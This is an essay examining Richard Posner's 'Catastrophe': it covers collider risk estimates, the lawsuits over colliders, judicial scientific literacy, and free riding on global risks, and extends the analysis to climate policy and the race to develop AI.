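"Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. To support the assumed chance of a flawed argument, the paper cites estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received close scrutiny, though it acknowledges that the rate may be lower in physics.

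If the same two guesses apply to Brookhaven, the risk over ten years is 1 in a million, which matches Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million a year. His figure is therefore less absurd than it looks beside the theoretical estimate. But nobody knows the chance of disaster if the physicists are wrong, and it could be much smaller than one in a thousand. Most mistakes about strangelets would still leave the collider harmless, because a disaster would require several separate arguments to fail in the same direction. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the danger from errors. The evidence from the Moon and the stars partly serves this purpose, although Kent warned that it relies on some of the same theory.

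### Scientists as judges of their own risks

Posner complained that scientists seek knowledge, which is a different goal from safety. An honest physicist can accept a risk that the public would refuse, because the physicist values the discovery more. A scientist who raises an alarm may also damage the field's funding and their own career. Posner concluded that scientists cannot be the only judges of the risks they create.

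The Brookhaven affair gives Posner considerable support. The laboratory's director picked the reviewers. Dar and colleagues worked wholly or partly at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which was planning similar experiments. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero wrote in 2000 that most colleagues with whom he had privately discussed the matter seemed more worried about public relations than about complete objectivity.

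Yet Calogero and Kent were also physicists, and CERN helped fund Kent's critique. Critics within the profession found the errors and prompted the reviewers to correct their paper, but did not prompt anyone to reconsider the decision to proceed. The case is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders should decide how much risk is acceptable than that self-interest corrupts physicists' analysis.

In the United States the outsiders would often be lawyers, serving as judges, regulators or legislators. Posner thought most of them were scientifically illiterate, meaning too uncomfortable with science and mathematics to question an expert. He did not expect them to do research, and his model was the antitrust bar, whose members are mostly not economists but use economics comfortably because their cases require it. Similar ease with science would have been enough to catch the worst mistakes in the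 Brookhaven review, since a person can see without understanding quarks that a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the world is not a comfortable margin.

Posner proposed science training for some law students and a board that would review dangerous research projects. He also considered a science court, a specialised body for scientific disputes, but had doubts about it. According to Joseph St. Cyr's (2006) review of *Catastrophe*, Posner also wanted a centre where scientists, lawyers and others would assess catastrophic risks together.

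### The collider lawsuits

Opponents soon went to court, mostly over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which is far more powerful than Brookhaven's collider. Some people feared that it would produce a black hole that would swallow the earth. Johnson describes suits in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene and gave no reasons.

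In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii without a lawyer. They could not reach CERN directly, so they relied on a law that requires an environmental study before major federal projects. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that America's share in the collider was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but suggested that it belonged in politics. Winning would only have paused American participation until officials had written the study. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs' speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing, the right to bring a case.

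A judge with a doctorate in particle physics would have faced the same treaty and the same statute, so ignorance of physics did not decide these cases. The rule on standing is a deeper obstacle for catastrophic risks, because courts applying it turn away people who fear an unlikely harm, however large. Ordinary accident law can wait until harm occurs, because victims can then sue and the prospect of paying them makes people careful, but nobody could sue after the end of the world.

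American courts can sometimes stop conduct merely because it is dangerous, but Johnson found few examples. Safety rules usually make such orders unnecessary, but no agency sets rules for the risk that an accelerator will destroy the planet. His closest precedent is a 1946 case in which a railway asked a court to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above the railway's track. The trial judge refused because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

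Opponents of a collider could cite that sentence, but taken literally it would also close the railway, since every train carries some risk of death. One of the two doctrines treats a small probability as nothing, and the other treats it as decisive. Posner's complaint is persuasive here, because judges who were comfortable with expected loss could instead ask how small the probability is and how much the activity is worth.

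Scientific literacy would also have mattered if a collider case had reached a full hearing. Any physicist qualified to testify might have a career at stake, and CERN boasts that half the world's particle physicists come there for research. Johnson suggests that judges look at what they can assess without settling the physics, including signs of careless work, bias and wishful thinking among the experts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly argues that when a CERN physicist speaks of odds below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, as one did, a judge should ask how likely the estimate itself is to be wrong.

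### Can judges learn science?

Posner returned to the subject as a judge in *Jackson v. Pollion* (2013), in which a prisoner had sued two staff members for failing to give him his blood-pressure medicine. According to Maximilian Viski-Hanka's *2+2=5*, Posner complained that the prisoner's lawyer and both lower-court judges had ignored the medical questions and cited no medical literature. He still agreed with the result, so although the case is good evidence of the habit he disliked, it is weak evidence that the habit does much harm.

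Paternity cases are a better example of harm. In *Significant Statistics*, Meyerson and Meyerson describe courts that assume a 50 per cent chance that the accused man is the father, whatever the other evidence, before they add the result of a DNA test. This makes a weak case look stronger than it is.

David Faigman (2025), in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, argues that scientific illiteracy in law starts with who becomes a lawyer. In 2023 only 6.6 per cent of applicants to American law schools had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court has given judges more scientific questions to decide. Faigman considers it "deeply unlikely" that judges will become better trained, since many went to law school to avoid mathematics. He is almost as doubtful about science courts, because American lawyers are attached to a system in which each side presents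 its own experts.

He proposes instead that independent scientists review the experts' reports, as they review articles for journals. He had already tried this through a company, which closed in 2020. Many lawyers preferred reviews that supported their side, and several judges were reluctant to hire a business. The proposal suits medicine or statistics, where independent reviewers are easy to find. In a collider case, the reviewers would come from the same small profession whose independence was in doubt, unless the court also asked specialists in risk.

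Judges who want to learn about science can use the reference manual on scientific evidence that the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, has published since 1994. But in February 2026 the center withdrew the climate chapter from the new edition after Republican state attorneys general called the chapter biased. Experts had already written the explanation, so ignorance was not the obstacle in that case.

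In his Slate review, Rosen objected more generally to Posner's remedies, arguing that choosing which risks to run is a political decision that experts have no special right to make. This is a strong argument against giving a science court or a review board the final word. Physicists can estimate the chance of a strangelet, but their training does not qualify them to decide what chance the public should accept in return for knowledge about quarks. Kent also thought that policy on such risks should follow the majority's view.

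Rosen's objection weakens Posner's case for scientific literacy much less. Voters and their representatives can make the choice only if someone tells them plainly what the odds are and how uncertain those odds are. At Brookhaven, reviewers told the public that the risk was negligible, then later withdrew part of their argument. A review board that published its findings and left the decision to elected officials would answer most of Rosen's objection, although those officials would still have the short political horizons and high attention thresholds that Posner complained of.

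## Why countries leave shared risks to each other, from global warming to AI

Even officials who understood the science and planned decades ahead would have a reason to do too little to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, meaning that it reaches every country, including those that did not help pay for it.

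If a measure costs 10 and spares the world an expected loss of 100, a country that receives 25 per cent of the benefit gains 25. It will pay for the measure alone, and other countries will be protected for free. But a country that receives 5 per cent gains only 5, so it will not pay the full cost. In a world of twenty equal countries, nobody would pay, although each could get protection worth 5 for 0.5 if they split the cost equally.

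Even the large country buys too little protection if it can choose how much to buy. It stops when one more unit of spending would cut its own expected loss by only one unit, although the same spending would cut the world's expected loss by four.

The economist Mancur Olson set out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Posner applied it to disasters. In his Project Syndicate column, Posner wrote that poorer and smaller countries may "drag their heels" in the hope that richer ones will pay, and that richer countries may hold back too, because paying would encourage more free riding.

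If Posner is right, even the country with 25 per cent of the benefit may refuse. Refusing means giving up a net gain of 15, which makes sense only if it persuades others to contribute. Posner's column gives no example, but American climate policy provides one. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would limit American emissions without also binding developing countries. The senators disliked free riding, but they also feared losing industry to the exempt countries.

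Free riding doesn't explain the neglect of asteroids. Americans were about 5 per cent of the world's population, so their share of Posner's expected loss of $12 billion a year was about $600 million, some 150 times what NASA spent on the threat. Posner seems to have recognised this, since Stone reports that he did not expect free riding to stop the United States from building an asteroid defence, which might cost only a few billion dollars over several years.

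Global warming is a better example than an asteroid, because one country can deflect an asteroid for everybody but no country can stop global warming alone. Even if a country cuts its emissions to zero, its climate still depends on what the others emit.

### Posner's emissions tax

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to limit their emissions and exempted developing ones, including China. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner argued that this was too much if warming was gradual, since he expected cheaper technology to solve that problem anyway, and too little if warming became abrupt. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so a 20 per cent cut in emissions only makes the concentration rise 20 per cent more slowly.

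Posner wanted a heavy tax on emissions, mainly to force the invention of new technology. At first, drivers and power companies would have few alternatives to fossil fuels, so emissions might hardly fall. But burning fuel would become so expensive that companies would pay for research into substitutes. He proposed taxing net emissions, so a company could also cut its bill by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Without the tax, nobody would have a reason to buy carbon-removal technology.

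The tax also offered a way around free riding. Posner thought that because car makers sell worldwide, taxes in North America, the European Union and Japan would be enough to make them develop cleaner cars, even if China had no such tax.

Posner was right that technology can spread to countries that did not pay for it. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from large solar plants became about 85 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2020, and every country could buy the panels. But German subsidies and Chinese support for manufacturers did more to lower prices than carbon taxes did. Posner preferred a tax to subsidies, partly because he did not want governments choosing which technologies to back.

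He also argued against simply waiting for better science. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that warming will cost $1 trillion in twenty years, and that scientists will know for certain in ten. Controls costing $500 billion at that point would prevent the loss. Modest controls now, costing $100 billion, would speed up invention and halve the later bill to $250 billion. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the expected costs in today's money are:

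Wait ten years: 70% × $372 billion = $260 billion

Modest controls now: $100 billion + 70% × $186 billion = $230 billion

Posner wrote that $500 billion due in ten years is worth about $425 billion today, though at his own discount rate it is worth $372 billion. His conclusion still holds with the correct figure, but it depends on his assumption that modest controls would halve the later cost.

Parson criticized the same weakness. He thought the call for a substantial tax was about right but "neither new nor especially provocative", and he complained that Posner never said how large the tax should be or how quickly governments should introduce it. Innovation also costs money. Posner did not use published estimates of the cost of holding carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level, which ranged from a few tenths of a per cent to a few per cent of future output.

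The law professor Lisa Heinzerling found Posner's climate views close to those of mainstream environmentalists. In a review excerpted in the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), she argued that his remarks on unknowable probabilities undermined the cost-benefit analysis he still defended.

### A world agency and the libertarian reply

Posner also proposed an international environmental agency under the United Nations, which would enforce a modified Kyoto Protocol. If it could punish free riders, refusing to cut emissions would be worse for a country than cutting them. But a country that refuses to cut its emissions can also refuse to join the agency, or leave it. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol when it was about to miss its target. A critic quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) called Posner's proposals "surprisingly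 impractical", which is a fair description of this one.

Stone doubted that the agency was necessary, because California had passed a law in 2002 to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The theory of free riding predicts that a single American state would not pass such a law, since it receives a tiny share of the benefit.

Libertarians worried instead that the agency might work. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006) complains that all of Posner's remedies give more power to the state, which it calls the greatest danger to human life. It cites an estimate that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. It also points out that the US Department of Energy owned the Brookhaven collider and that no company would have built one for profit. On this view, ending the subsidy would have ended the risk without a review board.

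This reply is strongest on weapons, since governments built the nuclear arsenals and the largest biological weapons programmes. It is weakest on asteroids, where the reviewer expected scientists and private foundations to organise a defence. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, an American charity, announced a privately funded telescope to search for asteroids, but it raised far too little money and gave up. The reviewer also admitted that car emissions are a harder problem for libertarians, because no private owner has an obvious claim against millions of drivers.

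A self-described "somewhat libertarian" investor raised a milder objection in a review for the *Bayesian Investor Blog* (2005), arguing that people can choose between governments when there are many, whereas a single central authority has the faults of a monopoly. This is a real drawback of any agency strong enough to stop free riding. The reviewer thought Posner treated worries about sovereignty as little more than a quarrel over the relative power of nations.

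### Bostrom, Wiener and Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea of public goods to human extinction before Posner did. He wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that reducing such risks is a global public good, so markets may supply too little of it. He added that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse failing to act against a major existential risk.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom extended the argument to future generations, who would receive most of the benefit of human survival but cannot pay or vote. Suppose 99 of the 100 units of benefit in the earlier example go to people not yet born. Everyone alive today would then share only 1 unit, and if they cared only about themselves, they would not spend 10 to get it, even under a perfectly enforced treaty. Posner's agency would not solve this, because the governments behind it would answer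 only to the living.

The law professor Jonathan Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that rare catastrophes differ from ordinary problems of shared resources. People who overfish a lake can see the stock shrink and may learn to cooperate, but they have no such chance to learn from a catastrophe that has never happened before. Wiener attributed the neglect of these risks to a lack of memorable examples, numbness to very large death tolls, and weak deterrence, since a catastrophe may leave nobody to punish those responsible. He expected experts to worry about them more than the public does. His account explains the neglect of asteroids better than free riding does.

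Toby Ord, another philosopher, combined most of these explanations in *The Precipice* (2020). He called protection from existential risk a public good shared across countries and generations, and he also blamed short political cycles and the availability heuristic. As an example of neglect, he noted that the body overseeing the biological weapons treaty had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Any rich country could easily have doubled that sum, so Posner's attention threshold explains the figure better than free riding does.

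Later writers have often cited Posner without taking up his account of free riding. In *The future of humanity*, Bostrom (2009) lists him among eminent people worried about human survival, and notes that he called the risk "significant" but gave no number. He also warns that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) mention Posner's book as part of a surge of interest in the subject. Posner added to Bostrom's brief remark of 2002 by describing how governments behave, including rich countries that hold back and officials with too much to do.

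### What Posner wrote about AI

The publisher's description of *Catastrophe*, which Labyrinth Books reprints, mentions "conquest by superintelligent robots", but the book gives the subject little space. Mises Daily quotes Posner as imagining that such robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". In Stone's summary, Posner argued that because chess is a model of war and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, robots "several generations from now" might be able to beat any nation in a war. Posner thought the hardware would be powerful enough but the software would be difficult to write. He set the danger aside as decades away.

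Two early readers disagreed with this treatment. Stone thought machines with human intelligence might be closer than Posner assumed, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers to be able to reason by 2030 or 2040. The *Bayesian Investor Blog* expressed disappointment that Posner had paid so little attention to AI, and guessed that he saw it as an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve.

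In his fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner took "modest comfort" from the belief that the worst dangers were several decades away, which left time to prepare, but he wrote that "we must begin".

People have continued to overestimate how much time there is. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. The forecasts were about abilities and revenue, not catastrophe, but their errors weaken any case for delay that relies on having decades left.

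### Rivalry over AI

The American government has treated AI as a contest with China. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that President Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

Rivalry, like free riding, can keep a country from taking a precaution, but a rival holds back because it fears that others won't take the precaution, not because it hopes they will. Suppose that two countries each receive 25 per cent of the benefit of slowing AI development, and that each loses 10 by slowing down. If both slow down, the world avoids harm of 100 and each country has a net gain of 15. If only one does, the other soon builds the same systems, so the world avoids harm of perhaps 20. The country that slowed down gains 5, loses 10 and also falls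 behind. Each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, unless it valued the lead at more than 10.

Companies face the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system act as its developers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay. The estimate does not count any benefit from the security work itself, but it suggests that a company slowing down alone postpones those capabilities very little. Anthropic delayed training anyway, which a simple theory of free riding would not have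 predicted.

Britain has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so it has little reason to act alone. In February 2025, it joined the United States in declining to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. By November 2026, however, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for an international compact to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). But he also indicated that international principles should come before a British law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). Posner would have predicted that Britain would wait for others, although it was also trying to organise them.

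Some American states have not waited to regulate advanced AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Like California's car law, these laws protect people far beyond the states that passed them. The states most likely passed them anyway because companies bear most of the expense, so the laws cost the states little.

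The federal government has also intervened more than its talk of a race suggests. In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

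### Attention, warnings and profits

Posner's argument about short political horizons applies reasonably well to AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. If the chance were 10 per cent and spread evenly, it would be about 1 per cent a year, the same as for Posner's tsunami. Politicians would then have the same reason to gamble on leaving office before the disaster, while AI's economic and military benefits arrive much sooner.

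Posner's psychological causes fit AI less well. Imagination cost and the attention threshold would both lead people to ignore a danger nobody has experienced. But public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). The same issue gives Hubinger's estimate. Posner also expected scientists to play down the risks of their own work, but some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from people who build it, though many of their colleagues continue to build it.

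Money is a bigger obstacle with AI than in most of Posner's examples. Nobody makes a profit from asteroids, but Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use, earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Posner did consider such interests. According to St. Cyr's review, he notes that politicians who criticise nuclear power may lose campaign funds. But he saw the collider as a project that only taxpayers would fund, and the libertarian reviewer treated a privately built one as a "fun" hypothetical. Private investors now pay for much of the most advanced AI, so cutting a government subsidy would not stop it.
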